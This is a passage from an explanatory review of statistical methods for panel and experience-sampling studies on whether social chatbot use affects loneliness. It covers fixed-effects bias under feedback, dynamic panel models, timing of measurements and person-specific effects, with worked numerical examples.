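The "dominant" cause switches even though an extra hour of chatbot use and an extra point of loneliness have the same effects in both groups. In an RI-CLPM, the relevant spread is how much people vary around their own usual level, which adds another way for studies to differ. If a study measures loneliness with a good scale but chatbot use with one vague question, the noise in the use measure will usually weaken the path from use to loneliness. The two influences may also peak after different delays, so a different lag between surveys could change which one looks larger.

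*How to Evaluate Causal Dominance Hypotheses in Lagged Effects Models* (2023) goes further and states that common methods cannot evaluate claims about which lagged effect is dominant. The paper tests a statistical criterion that compares such hypotheses directly. Such a criterion can help establish whether one standardized coefficient is reliably larger than the other in a given study, but the comparison still depends on the variables' spread, how they are measured and the lag between measurements. Reporting each path in its own units, such as points of loneliness per weekly hour of use, is more useful because someone deciding whether to use a chatbot less needs to know what an hour less would do, whichever path is stronger.

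## Fixed-effects analysis and the problem of feedback

Economists and sociologists often use fixed-effects analysis, a regression that compares each person only with themselves, to remove stable differences between people. It is simpler than the RI-CLPM and needs no assumptions about how people's usual levels are distributed. But selection during the study is a serious problem for it, because its estimates can be wrong when loneliness changes how much people later use chatbots.

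### Subtracting each person's average

The fixed-effects equation for person i at wave t is

L(i,t) = α(i) + w(t) + β·U(i,t) + e(i,t)

L is loneliness and U is social chatbot use, as before. The person effect α(i) stands for everything about a person that stays constant during the study and has a constant influence on their loneliness, such as their childhood. The wave effect w(t) stands for whatever shifts everybody's loneliness equally in a given wave. The error e(i,t) covers everything else. Researchers want to estimate β, the difference that one more hour of chatbot use makes to a person's loneliness in the same wave.

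Researchers can remove α(i) without measuring it. A person's average loneliness over all waves contains the same α(i) as each single score, so subtracting the average from each score removes it. Statisticians call this the within transformation. Here it is for three invented people, with each score's distance from that person's average in brackets.

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Wave 4 | Average |
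|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora: hours of use | 0 (−1) | 2 (+1) | 0 (−1) | 2 (+1) | 1 |
| Dora: loneliness | 5 (+0.5) | 4 (−0.5) | 5 (+0.5) | 4 (−0.5) | 4.5 |
| Emil: hours of use | 3 (−2) | 5 (0) | 7 (+2) | 5 (0) | 5 |
| Emil: loneliness | 7 (+1) | 6 (0) | 5 (−1) | 6 (0) | 6 |
| Fay: hours of use | 10 (0) | 10 (0) | 10 (0) | 10 (0) | 10 |
| Fay: loneliness | 8 (0) | 7 (−1) | 8 (0) | 9 (+1) | 8 |

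An ordinary regression on the twelve raw pairs of scores gives a slope of +0.33, because Fay uses chatbots most and is the loneliest. The fixed-effects slope uses only the departures in brackets. The products of each departure in use and the matching departure in loneliness add up to −2 for Dora, −4 for Emil and 0 for Fay, a total of −6. The squared departures in use add up to 4, 8 and 0, a total of 12. The slope is −6 / 12 = −0.5, so an extra hour of use goes with half a point less loneliness.

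If Dora had been three points lonelier at every wave, the answer would still be −0.5. A stable trait can't affect the answer, even if nobody measured it, as long as the trait's influence is also stable. But if shyness makes people lonelier only after they leave home for university, and some participants leave home halfway through the study, subtracting averages won't remove all of the influence of shyness.

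### Wave effects and people who change

Fay contributes nothing to the slope because her use never changes. Emil, whose use changes most, supplies two thirds of the information, and Dora supplies the rest. A panel of 2,000 people may therefore provide little information about chatbots if only 150 of them start, stop or noticeably change their use.

Even large panels often contain little change within individuals. *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness* (Marttila, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) followed 753 Finnish adults through six half-yearly surveys. Differences between people made up 76.5% of the variation in loneliness and 78.9% of the variation in problematic internet use, which left less than a quarter of each for a within-person analysis.

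The estimate also depends mostly on people whose chatbot use changes, as in the RI-CLPM. Long-standing nightly users hardly affect it, and newcomers may react differently from them. The model assumes that stopping reverses the effect of starting. Suppose one person starts using a chatbot for an hour a day and becomes a point lonelier, while another gives up an hour a day and stays as lonely as before. The fixed-effects estimate is then half a point per hour, which matches neither person's experience.

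People whose chatbot use stays constant still help estimate the wave effects. Suppose that between September and December, these people become 0.6 points lonelier, perhaps because of the dark evenings. Others use chatbots two hours more in December and become 0.4 points lonelier. Without wave effects, the estimate is 0.4 / 2 = +0.2 points per hour, so chatbots look harmful. With wave effects, it is (0.4 − 0.6) / 2 = −0.1, because loneliness rose less among people who used chatbots more than among those whose use stayed the same. Wave effects only absorb changes common to everyone, so they don't account for one participant's breakup or new job.

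### Why past loneliness must not alter later use

Fixed-effects analysis assumes strict exogeneity, which means that the unexplained part of a person's loneliness at any wave is unrelated to their chatbot use at every wave, including later ones. This assumption fails if loneliness affects later use, for example if a man talks to a chatbot more in April because he had an unusually lonely March.

The researcher subtracts the man's average use from his March use, and that average includes April. Because his loneliness in March affected his use in April, his adjusted March use depends on how lonely he was in March, even if he hadn't yet used a chatbot.

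Selection that was complete before the study does not bias the estimate. If people who have always been lonely use chatbots more at every wave, subtracting each person's average removes that difference. The problem arises when people become lonelier during the study and then turn to chatbots, which is one of the two effects the study is meant to detect.

#### An example in which chatbots do nothing

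Suppose chatbot use never affects loneliness. Each person's loneliness varies around their usual level as independent noise with variance 1, so a lonely wave says nothing about the next one. But people respond to a lonely wave by using chatbots more at the next:

U(t) = 0.5·L(t−1) + v(t)

The noise v has variance 0.75, which gives use a variance of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.

Researchers can remove stable traits by first differencing, which means regressing the change in loneliness since the last wave on the change in use. The covariance of the two changes has four parts, and three are zero. The fourth is the covariance between loneliness at the earlier wave and use at the later wave. It enters with a minus sign because earlier loneliness is subtracted, so the total is −0.5. The change in use has variance 1 + 1 = 2, so the slope is −0.5 / 2 = −0.25.

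Chatbots therefore appear to reduce loneliness even when they have no effect. People use them more after an unusually lonely survey wave, and their loneliness then returns to its usual level by itself. Because use rises as loneliness falls, the regression counts the fall as an effect of the chatbot.

#### More waves, and loneliness that lasts

First differencing gives a slope of −0.25 however many waves there are. Subtracting each person's average gives a slope of −0.5 / T with T waves, which is also −0.25 when there are two. A longer panel helps the second method because each wave makes up a smaller share of a person's average, so one wave of loneliness and the extra use that follows distort the comparison less.

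This reassuring pattern depends on the assumption that loneliness does not carry over from one wave to the next. The right-hand column below changes only that assumption, so that half of any departure from a person's usual loneliness remains at the next wave.

| Number of waves | Estimate when loneliness does not carry over | Estimate when half of it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.250 | −0.071 |
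| 4 | −0.125 | +0.031 |
| 6 | −0.083 | +0.088 |
| 10 | −0.050 | +0.145 |
| 20 | −0.025 | +0.195 |

The true effect of chatbot use on loneliness is zero in every row. When loneliness carries over from one wave to the next, longer panels make the error worse and move it in the other direction, towards +0.25. This happens because people who were lonely at the last wave now use chatbots more and are still somewhat lonely, so use and loneliness are high at the same time.

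Larger samples don't remove the false benefit either. With 500 people, four waves and no carry-over, the standard error is about 0.026, so the false estimate of −0.125 is nearly five standard errors from zero.

The gap between surveys determines which column is more realistic. In the Finnish data, only about 5% of a departure from a person's usual loneliness carried over to the next survey six months later, which is close to the left-hand column. Weekly surveys would probably be closer to the right-hand one.

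Selection alone can make chatbots look helpful or harmful, depending on how quickly lonely people turn to them. If they do so within the same wave instead of the next, with the same strength of 0.5 and no carry-over, both methods give +0.5 for any number of waves.

With three or more waves, researchers can easily check their analysis by comparing the results of first differencing and subtracting averages. If strict exogeneity holds and the effect has the timing they assumed, the two estimates should differ only by chance. In the four-wave example, they are −0.25 and −0.125. Similar estimates don't show that the analysis is right, however, because with immediate selection both methods give the same wrong answer.

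### Lagging chatbot use

Many researchers try to avoid feedback by relating loneliness to chatbot use at the previous wave, reasoning that December's loneliness can't have caused September's use. In the original example with four waves, this changes the fixed-effects estimate from −0.125 to −0.083, which is still wrong because each person's average still mixes earlier and later waves. Leszczensky and Wolbring (2019) explain in *How to Deal With Reverse Causality Using Panel Data* that lagging the predictor replaces strict exogeneity with an assumption that is about as strong, namely that the unmeasured influences on loneliness don't persist from wave to wave.

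Lagged first differences do better in this example. With this method, researchers regress the change in loneliness from wave 2 to wave 3 on the change in use from wave 1 to wave 2. The slope is correctly zero, because nobody's use at waves 1 and 2 can respond to their loneliness at waves 2 and 3.

This method can get the sign of an effect wrong if the effect is faster than the researchers assumed. *Getting the Lags Right* (Allison, 2022) describes a case that Stephen Vaisey and Andrew Miles discovered in three-wave panels. If the predictor affects the outcome only within the same wave, a fixed-effects model with a lagged predictor gives exactly −0.5 times the true effect. Suppose an hour of chatbot use makes people 0.4 points lonelier in the same wave, and the effect is gone by the next. The model would then estimate that an hour of use makes them 0.2 points less lonely one wave later. This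 happens because when people's use and loneliness rise at wave 2, both mostly return to normal at wave 3.

In Allison's preliminary simulations, the sign could also reverse with four or more waves, with the earlier outcome in the model, and with feedback from the outcome to the predictor. An unexpected finding that earlier chatbot use reduces loneliness could therefore mean that chatbot use immediately increases it, and an unexpected finding of an increase could mean that chatbot use brings immediate relief.

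### Adding earlier loneliness

Another remedy is to include the previous wave's loneliness as a predictor. Economists call the result a dynamic panel model:

L(i,t) = α(i) + w(t) + ρ·L(i,t−1) + β·U(i,t) + e(i,t)

The coefficient ρ measures how much loneliness carries over from one month to the next. Holding last month's loneliness constant is appealing because people may choose their chatbot use in response to it. Researchers can also replace this month's chatbot use, U(i,t), with last month's, U(i,t−1), or include both.

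This model doesn't work when researchers subtract each person's average. Stephen Nickell showed in 1981 that the estimate of ρ is then biased in short panels. The average subtracted from earlier loneliness includes scores from later waves, and those scores contain the errors that the model assumes are unrelated to its predictors. If loneliness has no carry-over, the estimate of ρ is −0.5 with three waves, −0.33 with four and −0.2 with six. If the real carry-over is 0.5, the estimate is −0.25 with three waves and 0.17 with six. According to Leszczensky and Wolbring, the bias can remain substantial even with more than ten waves.

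A bad estimate of ρ can also bias the estimate of β, the effect of chatbot use on loneliness, so it matters even to a researcher who only cares about chatbots. In the invented example, the estimate of β is correctly zero, but that is because last wave's loneliness is the only thing that links use to the past. Suppose chatbot use is also partly a habit, so that half of any unusual use carries over to the next wave. With three waves, the model then gives an estimate of −0.17 for β, though the true effect is still zero.

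Random intercepts don't solve the problem if researchers add the earlier outcome to an ordinary mixed model, the kind psychologists often use for repeated measurements. Statistical Horizons, a provider of statistics seminars, warns that this usually leads to severe bias and that many researchers outside economics don't know it. An ordinary mixed model assumes that a person's random intercept is unrelated to the predictors, but one of the predictors is now loneliness at the last wave, which tends to be higher in people who are generally lonely. The RI-CLPM avoids this problem by applying carry-over only to departures from a person's usual level.

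#### Instruments from earlier waves

Manuel Arellano and Stephen Bond popularised a solution in 1991. Their method analyses changes from one wave to the next (first differences), which removes α(i), and uses scores from earlier waves as instruments. An instrument predicts the change in chatbot use but is unrelated to the unexplained part of the change in loneliness. Researchers estimate the effect using only the part of the change in use that the instrument predicts.

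In the original example, use at wave 2 can serve as an instrument for the change in use from wave 2 to wave 3. People with unusually high use at wave 2 tend to drop back by wave 3, so the covariance between the instrument and the change in use is −1. The covariance between the instrument and the change in loneliness over the same period is 0. Dividing the second covariance by the first gives an estimated effect of 0, which is correct, whereas ordinary first differencing gave −0.25.

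This works because current use only has to be unrelated to current and future errors, a weaker condition that econometricians call sequential exogeneity. Use at wave 2 may therefore depend on loneliness at wave 1, but not on the errors at waves 2 and 3. The condition still assumes that people do not turn to chatbots during the same wave in which they become lonely.

The instruments can also be weak. If people's use drifts without returning to a usual level, earlier use hardly predicts later changes, and the estimates become unreliable. Leszczensky and Wolbring add that the method needs a large sample and can be biased when it uses many instruments. The method also requires errors that don't persist, so a bereavement that raises loneliness for several waves, beyond what ρ accounts for, would make the instruments invalid.

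#### The maximum-likelihood model

In 2017, Allison, Richard Williams and Enrique Moral-Benito showed how to estimate a dynamic panel model by maximum likelihood with the structural equation software that psychologists already use for cross-lagged models. They treat α(i) as an unobserved variable and allow it to correlate with chatbot use at all waves and with loneliness at the first wave. These correlations control for stable traits without subtracting averages or taking differences.

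To allow for feedback, the model also lets the error in loneliness at each wave correlate with chatbot use at later waves. Researchers therefore don't have to specify why lonely people use chatbots more or whether the relationship is linear. Like the Arellano-Bond method, the model still assumes that errors don't persist from wave to wave.

### What the simulations recommend

Leszczensky and Wolbring compared these methods on simulated data with known effects. They created 500 data sets for each of 36 scenarios, and each data set followed 500 people over five waves. The predictor affected the outcome in the same wave, in the next wave, or equally in both. The scenarios also differed in how much the outcome carried over from one wave to the next, whether unmeasured stable traits influenced both variables, and whether the outcome affected the predictor one wave later. The researchers fitted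 each model with the current predictor, the lagged predictor, or both.

Ordinary fixed-effects models gave biased estimates when there was feedback. The Arellano-Bond and maximum-likelihood models recovered the true effects even with both stable traits and feedback, and the maximum-likelihood estimates were more precise. But the maximum-likelihood model had to include both the current and the lagged predictor. When the true effect was immediate and the model included only the lagged predictor, it estimated a significant negative effect that didn't exist. Leszczensky and Wolbring therefore recommend the maximum-likelihood model with both predictors.

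Their own checks showed limits to this advice. When there were only three waves and the data included both feedback and stable traits, the standard errors were so large that most estimates were compatible with both no effect and the true effect of 1. The number of waves seemed to matter more than the number of people. The recommended model was biased too when errors were slightly correlated (0.2) between neighbouring waves. In every scenario, the timing of the surveys matched the timing of the effects, which nobody can guarantee in studies of chatbots and loneliness.

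#### Feedback within the same wave

Allison agrees with the choice of estimation method but objects to including current use. If the model lets use affect loneliness within the same wave, researchers can't know whether they are estimating the effect of use on loneliness or of loneliness on use. In Leszczensky and Wolbring's scenarios, any feedback was delayed by one wave. Allison simulated 10,000 people over six waves, with the outcome affecting the predictor immediately. The recommended model estimated a same-wave effect of 0.41 when the true value was zero, and it also got the lagged effect wrong.

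For chatbots, this scenario is at least as plausible as delayed feedback. Someone who feels lonely on Tuesday can open an app on Tuesday, and a survey covering the past month would record both in the same wave. The recommended model could then show an immediate effect of chatbot use on loneliness when the loneliness had actually led to the chatbot use.

Allison proposes leaving out current use and letting the unexplained parts of use and loneliness at the same wave correlate, as cross-lagged panel models do. This gave approximately correct lagged effects in every scenario Allison tried, but it doesn't estimate the same-wave effect. No scenario combined an immediate effect of the predictor with carry-over in the predictor. When both are present, the lagged coefficient would pick up part of the immediate effect, as it does in cross-lagged models. Allison describes the evidence as preliminary.

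#### An application to loneliness

In the Finnish study, Marttila and colleagues used the maximum-likelihood model with current and lagged predictors. They studied problematic internet use, meaning poorly controlled use that causes distress and interferes with daily life, rather than chatbot use. When people scored one standard deviation higher on problematic use, they were 0.12 standard deviations lonelier in the same wave. In a separate model with the roles reversed, when people were one standard deviation lonelier, they scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on problematic use. Both estimates had a standard error of 0.04. Neither variable had a significant effect on the other after six or twelve months.

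Marttila and colleagues call the same-wave results reciprocal effects, but the evidence that influence runs both ways is weak. Each model counts the whole same-wave association as an effect in one direction, so both coefficients could be positive even if only loneliness influenced internet use, or if bad months raised both. Adding general mental health and perceived stress to the models changed the estimates only slightly, which makes some common causes less likely but does not establish the direction of influence. Marttila and colleagues write that same-wave effects may reflect a sequence of events between surveys.

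The lagged results are more informative. The estimated effect of problematic use on loneliness six months later was −0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.09 to 0.02. If the model is right, any delayed increase in loneliness beyond what current use accounts for is probably small. A panel study of chatbot users would need similar precision to support a conclusion of no delayed harm.

### Two ideas of a stable level

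Dynamic panel models and the RI-CLPM both separate stable differences between people from changes within them, but they model the stable differences in different ways. In the RI-CLPM, a stable trait adds the same amount to a person's score at every wave and is unrelated to the person's departures from their expected score. In a dynamic panel model, α(i) raises or lowers loneliness at every wave, and part of each effect carries over to the next wave. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, calls α(i) an accumulating factor.

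Suppose an anxious temperament makes someone lonelier than average. In the RI-CLPM, the temperament might add two points to their loneliness at every wave. In a dynamic panel model, it might add one point at each wave, with half of any loneliness carrying over to the next. If the process began at wave 1, the two models imply the following extra loneliness.

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Wave 4 | Long run |
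|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RI-CLPM | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dynamic panel model | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 2 |

Usami explains that the two models are mathematically equivalent if the process has been running for a long time and the coefficients stay constant. With constant coefficients, they are also equivalent if the RI-CLPM allows people's stable traits to correlate with their scores at the first wave. In Usami's example data, this modified RI-CLPM and the dynamic panel model gave identical estimates. When the coefficients could vary from wave to wave, the estimates differed, and some cross-lagged effects were statistically significant in one model but not in another.

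An accumulating influence seems more realistic for people who recently started using chatbots. A shy person may use a companion a little more each month as a habit forms, so the influence of shyness on use grows during the study. The RI-CLPM's constant trait can account for only part of that growth and may leave the rest in the cross-lagged paths. A constant level is more plausible for long-term users with settled habits.

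Murayama and Gfrörer (2024), in *Thinking clearly about time-invariant confounders in cross-lagged panel models*, take the same approach to choosing a model. They ask under which conditions each model gives a reasonably accurate estimate when stable confounders are unmeasured. Researchers rarely know which conditions hold. Usami recommends choosing the model that best matches the process they expect and fitting the alternatives as a check. If chatbot use predicts later loneliness in only one of the models, the finding depends on what that model assumes about how temperament works, and a panel of three or four waves will seldom show whether the assumption is correct.

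## Experience sampling and usage logs

Experience sampling replaces a few long surveys months apart with dozens of very short ones hours apart, which participants answer on their phones during daily life. Researchers can then estimate a separate effect for each participant and see whether loneliness rises before or after a chat, but only over short periods.

### From prompt to estimate

Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of social media on well‑being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, followed 63 Dutch adolescents aged 14 and 15 for a week. Six times a day, the participants rated how happy they felt at that moment and reported how long they had used their favourite social media platforms in the past hour. They completed 2,155 questionnaires in all.

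A chatbot study could use the same schedule. At each prompt, participants would rate how lonely they feel from 0 to 100 and report how many minutes they have talked to a chatbot for company since the last prompt. The usual loneliness scales don't suit this purpose because they measure how often people lack companionship, which hardly changes over a few hours. Researchers often use a single question about the present moment instead, which is noisier than a full scale but quick enough to answer six times a day.

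The researchers then centre chatbot use on each person's mean, as in fixed-effects analysis. A multilevel model, which treats the prompts as grouped within people, relates departures from that mean to loneliness:

L(i,t) = α(i) + β(i)·[U(i,t) − Ū(i)] + e(i,t)

Ū(i) is person i's average use. The slope β differs from person to person, unlike in the fixed-effects equation. The model estimates both the average slope and how much the slopes vary.

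This equation links use and loneliness at the same prompt, so it can't show which came first. To show that, researchers need to estimate lagged effects in both directions. The equations for this are the same as in the RI-CLPM, except that each person has their own coefficients. Person i's path from chatbot use to later loneliness is q(i), and the path from loneliness to later use is q′(i).

Researchers can estimate such equations with dynamic structural equation modelling (DSEM), a Bayesian technique that combines multilevel and structural equation models with time-series analysis of single individuals (Valkenburg, Beyens and Keijsers, 2024, *Investigating Heterogeneity in (Social) Media Effects*). DSEM needs a lot of data from each participant. Valkenburg and colleagues used 126 prompts per person in their own studies, and found that with fewer than 50 answers, only personal effects of at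 least 0.20 standard deviations reached significance.

Having so many observations per person nearly eliminates the bias that Nickell found in short panels. The false carry-over shrinks from −0.5 with three waves to about −0.02 with 42 prompts. Dynamic structural equation modeling (DSEM) avoids most of the remaining bias by estimating each person's usual level within the model.

### Before and after a chat

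In *Bidirectional associations between smartphone usage and momentary well-being in young adults*, Elmer, Fernández and colleagues (2025) combined experience sampling with automatic phone logs from 225 people in Spain and two small Dutch samples of 17 and 13. For each prompt, they compared the person's loneliness with their phone use in the hour before and the hour after. People were lonelier than usual after using their phones more, especially for social media, and they used their phones more in the hour after feeling lonelier than usual. A monthly survey could not have separated these two patterns. Both links were weak, and no standardized estimate in the study was above 0.08.

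Short gaps also rule out many confounders. Someone who has just moved to a new town is equally new there at noon and at two o'clock, so the move can't explain why she is lonelier at two.

People often open a chatbot because something has just upset them. Imagine that a woman scores 40 for loneliness, her usual level, at the noon prompt. At one o'clock a friend cancels dinner, her loneliness jumps to 70, and she talks to a chatbot. At the two o'clock prompt she scores 50. Without the chatbot she would have scored 55, so the conversation lowered her loneliness by 5 points. In the data, however, chatbot use is followed by a 10-point rise in loneliness.

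If she had answered a prompt just before the conversation, when she was at 70, the data would show a fall of 20 points, 15 of which would have happened anyway as she got over the disappointment. A model that includes earlier loneliness can allow for this normal recovery, provided that she recovers at a similar speed when she doesn't open a chatbot. The model can't correct the first case, because no prompt recorded the jump to 70. Researchers could send a questionnaire whenever someone opens the chatbot and another when they close it, but they would still have to find comparable moments when the same person felt just as bad and did something else.

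Frequent prompts about chatbots may change behaviour by reminding people to use one or making them self-conscious about doing so. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a 21-day trial of the companion service Replika, the researchers waited until the end to ask for consent to collect participants' conversations, because people who knew that someone would read them might have chatted differently. Researchers can't hide a question about loneliness this way. Centring removes the effect if the questions make someone feel lonelier by the same amount throughout the study, but not if the effect wears off after a few days. People may also ignore prompts during a quarrel or an absorbing conversation, so the data can lack the moments that matter most.

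### How the gap between measurements changes the result

*The Role of Time in the Quest for Understanding Psychological Mechanisms* (Voelkle, Gische and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical clinician who studies how serotonin affects social anxiety in two patients. The estimated effect is −0.10 in a patient measured every 6 days and −0.25 in one measured every 24 days. The same process produced both estimates, and the patients seem to respond differently only because they were measured at different intervals.

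The same could happen with chatbots. If chatbot use takes the place of serotonin and loneliness the place of anxiety, Voelkle and colleagues' figures imply that the effect of use on loneliness after t days is

−(e^(−0.0176t) − e^(−0.0372t)).

In this invented process, unusual chatbot use fades by about 1.8% a day and lowers loneliness while it lasts. Loneliness meanwhile returns towards its usual level by about 3.7% a day. The effect on loneliness therefore grows at first and later disappears.

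| Gap between measurements | Estimated effect of use on later loneliness |
|---|---|
| 1 day | −0.02 |
| 6 days | −0.10 |
| 24 days | −0.25 |
| 38 days | −0.27 (the largest) |
| 90 days | −0.17 |
| 180 days | −0.04 |
| 365 days | 0.00 |

Chatbots would appear to hardly matter in a daily diary, to help considerably in a monthly panel, and to have no effect in a yearly panel. Voelkle and colleagues point out that, conversely, two studies with different gaps between measurements may report similar effects and appear to confirm each other even though the underlying processes are quite different.

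One recommended approach is to use continuous-time models, which estimate the underlying rates of change and then calculate the effect for any gap between measurements. These models can also handle uneven gaps, such as two hours between daytime prompts and ten hours overnight.

Marciano, Driver and colleagues (2022) applied such a model in *Dynamics of adolescents' smartphone use and well-being are positive but ephemeral*. For 45 days, 82 adolescents in Switzerland rated how good they felt each day while an app logged their phone use. More frequent phone use predicted slightly higher well-being, by 0.041 standard deviations after one day, 0.016 after seven days and 0.000 after thirty. About 82% of a departure from a person's usual well-being remained after one day, 26% after a week and less than 1% after a month.

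If these estimates are right, a monthly survey would have missed the effect. But the estimated effect of zero at thirty days doesn't show that phones have no long-term effects. The model assumes that each person keeps returning to a fixed baseline, at rates estimated largely from day-to-day changes. If phone use slowly shifted that baseline, 45 days would be too short to detect it.

The same limit applies to a chatbot that brings quick relief but slowly weakens friendships. Suppose each evening's conversation makes a user 5 points less lonely for two hours but raises their usual loneliness by 0.02 points. A two-week experience-sampling study would correctly detect the relief but almost certainly miss the harm, which adds up to less than 0.3 points in that time. After 180 evenings, the user's usual loneliness would be 3.6 points higher all day, while the nightly relief, averaged over sixteen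 waking hours, would be worth about 0.6 points, so the user would be worse off overall.

Voelkle and colleagues show how a third variable can cause such a reversal. In their example with serotonin, social anxiety and social withdrawal, a single dose of a drug first lowers anxiety and then raises it between about the fourth and eighth week. For chatbots, time spent with other people could be the third variable, so researchers should measure it along with loneliness.

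Researchers can also analyse one long diary at several timescales. The preprint *From days to months* used 100 days of reports from 479 adolescents to examine the link between social media use and stress by day, week, fortnight and month. It concludes that the effect on stress accumulates. The approach is promising, but 100 days provide only about three monthly averages per person. Monthly averaging also removes much of the daily noise, which can make a link look stronger even if no harm has accumulated.

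### When the average fits few people

If a chatbot makes half its users 5 points lonelier and the other half 5 points less lonely, its average effect is zero even though every user's loneliness changed. Neither between-person surveys nor within-person analyses that report only the average can detect these opposite effects.

In their one-week study, Beyens and colleagues found no average link between adolescents' happiness and passive social media use, such as viewing other people's posts. But estimates for individual adolescents ranged from −0.24 to +0.68. About 46% felt better when they had used social media passively, 10% felt worse, and 44% felt about the same.

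Valkenburg and colleagues describe a larger study of 387 adolescents, who each received 126 prompts over three weeks. Adolescents who browsed social media more than others had somewhat lower well-being (−0.12), while the average within-person effect was 0.00. Individual effects ranged from −0.30 to +0.35. About 20% had a negative effect larger than 0.05, about 20% had a positive one, and the remaining 60% had effects close to zero.

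These percentages are uncertain. An estimate from 126 observations of one person has a standard error of roughly 0.09. If browsing affected nobody and researchers analysed each adolescent separately, more than half of the estimates would be further than 0.05 from zero. DSEM reduces this problem by pulling uncertain individual estimates towards the average, and it estimates the real spread of effects separately from the noise. Some of the variation is therefore probably real, but researchers can't confidently identify from this study which adolescents make up the 20%. At most 5% of the adolescents had a statistically significant negative effect, and at most 3% a significant positive one.

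Valkenburg and colleagues also report that only 9% of the individual effects were close to the average, and infer that "the average person is rare". They counted an effect as close if it fell within the 95% credible interval for the average, which reflects how precisely the study estimated that average. With more participants, this interval would narrow and the 9% would shrink, even if the adolescents differed from one another no more than before.

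In *How should we investigate variation in the relation between social media and well-being?*, Johannes, Masur and colleagues (2024) object to the whole approach. They argue that nearly every psychological effect varies between people, so finding variation is no surprise. A model fitted to a group can show how widely effects vary in the population and which traits explain the variation, but conclusions about a particular person require a study of that person. They advise researchers to first test whether a model with individual slopes fits better than one with the same slope for everybody.

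Valkenburg and colleagues reply that this test is not very useful, because adding individual slopes almost always improves the fit. But in the 2020 study by Beyens and colleagues, individual slopes significantly improved the fit in only two of six such comparisons, which covered different platforms and measures of use. In that sample, there was good evidence that adolescents differed in some respects and little evidence that they differed in others.

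Some averages do describe most people. In the Dutch research, social media use was followed by more distraction on average (0.18), and the effect was in that direction for 76% of participants. Results also depend on the timescale and the outcome. *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (2026) analysed 44,211 daily diaries from 479 adolescents over 100 days and found consistently negative effects across well-being, self-esteem and friendship closeness for 60% of them, and a mix of harms and benefits for another 13.6%. Because the 60% is so far from the earlier 20%, it is unwise to treat either number as the share of adolescents whom social media harms.

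The effect on each individual is even harder to estimate for chatbots. Many people use them for company only occasionally, and someone who has two such conversations in three weeks provides almost no information about how those conversations affect them, even if they answer all 126 prompts. A study could recruit frequent users instead, but its results might not apply to anyone else.

### Reported use and logged use

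People are poor at estimating how much they use their devices. Wang, Aledavood and Kulshrestha (2025), in *Lonely individuals show distinct patterns of social media engagement*, cite research in which fewer than 10% of estimates came within 5% of the logged time, and some people overestimated their screen time by more than 60%. A 2021 meta-analysis by Parry and colleagues compared self-reports of digital media use with logs and, as Marciano and colleagues summarise it, found that the self-reports were seldom accurate. Asking about the past hour instead of the past month relies less on memory, but people still tend to overestimate.

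Whether these errors matter depends on their pattern. If a woman always reports twice her real use, her reported departures from her average also double, which halves the estimated effect per hour but doesn't change its sign. Random errors also weaken the estimate. If half of the variation in a person's reported use is error, the estimated effect is about half its real size. Errors that depend on mood are the worst. People who feel lonely may also feel that they have spent the whole evening with a chatbot, and their answers would then link use to loneliness even if their real use had been ordinary. Logs avoid this problem because the user's mood doesn't affect how a phone counts minutes.

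Wang and colleagues recruited German adults in 2023 and 2024, recorded which websites and apps they visited, and measured their loneliness once a month for six months with the three-item UCLA scale. The analysis covered 589 people on mobile devices and 851 on desktop computers, with some in both groups. An extra hour a day on social media was associated with a loneliness score about 0.09 points higher in the mobile group and 0.10 points higher in the desktop group, on a scale from 3 to 9. No other online activity they examined, such as news, games or shopping, was significantly associated with loneliness.

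Wang and colleagues had accurate logs and six waves of data, but theirs isn't a within-person result. They used an ordinary mixed model with a random intercept, and describe no centring on each person's mean. Without centring, the estimate falls between the link across people and the link within each person, which had opposite signs in the earlier example of Ana, Ben and Carla. Differences between people probably dominate the estimate here, since they made up about 70% of the unexplained variation in loneliness. The study also averaged social media use over the four weeks before each survey, so it can't show whether people became lonely before or after they used social media more.

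Chatbot logs also don't show why someone used the app. A log may show that someone spent forty minutes in ChatGPT, but not whether they wanted a recipe or comfort after a breakup. Researchers need the conversations themselves to identify social use, and many people won't share them. In the Character.AI survey by Zhang and colleagues, only about a fifth of participants donated transcripts. Even simple logging puts people off. In the study by Marciano and colleagues, 169 of the 264 students whose parents gave permission never installed the tracking app.

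Minutes of use may not be the most important thing to measure. Valkenburg and colleagues (2021), in *Adolescents' social media experiences and their self-esteem*, asked how positive or negative each experience on social media had been. For 78% of the adolescents, better experiences went with higher self-esteem. This may be partly because people in a good mood rate their experiences more positively. Still, a chatbot study that records only duration could not distinguish a comforting conversation from an upsetting one of the same length. The best design would combine logs of when people used a chatbot with short questions about why they opened it and how the conversation went.

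### Diary studies of chatbot users

Few researchers have used these methods to follow people's own use of chatbots. As of late 2026, most "diary studies" of chatbot users are qualitative, and they don't measure loneliness often enough to estimate lagged effects.

Two papers from September 2026 are typical. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) interviewed young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions and then invited them to keep a one-week diary. The diary had 13 prompts for screenshots of key moments in the relationship. The researchers chose not to ask for daily entries because these moments could have happened at any time since the relationship began. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) used the same kind of diary, with prompts about memorable activities, shared tasks and bedtime conversations. These diaries can reveal what people value in a companion, but not whether people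 were lonelier before or after a typical conversation, because participants chose moments that stood out and looked back on them later.

Trylińska-Tekielska, Fijałkowski and colleagues (2026) measured loneliness alongside participants' diaries in *A pilot study of human–AI conversational interaction*. But the study had only 19 participants, all psychology students, who chose whether to talk to a chatbot or a psychologist. Those who chose the chatbot may have differed from the others from the start, and the groups were too small to detect anything but very large differences.

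*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 research agenda, calls for studies that give young chatbot users momentary questionnaires often enough to capture changes in both use and suicide risk within the same person. For now, repeated measurements of chatbot users come mainly from trials, such as the 21-day Replika trial and the one by Zhao and colleagues, in which people gave up AI for two weeks. These trials are better suited to estimating effects, because the researchers decided who would use a chatbot. They reveal little about selection, because they don't record when people would have chosen to use one.

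## What within-person comparisons leave uncontrolled

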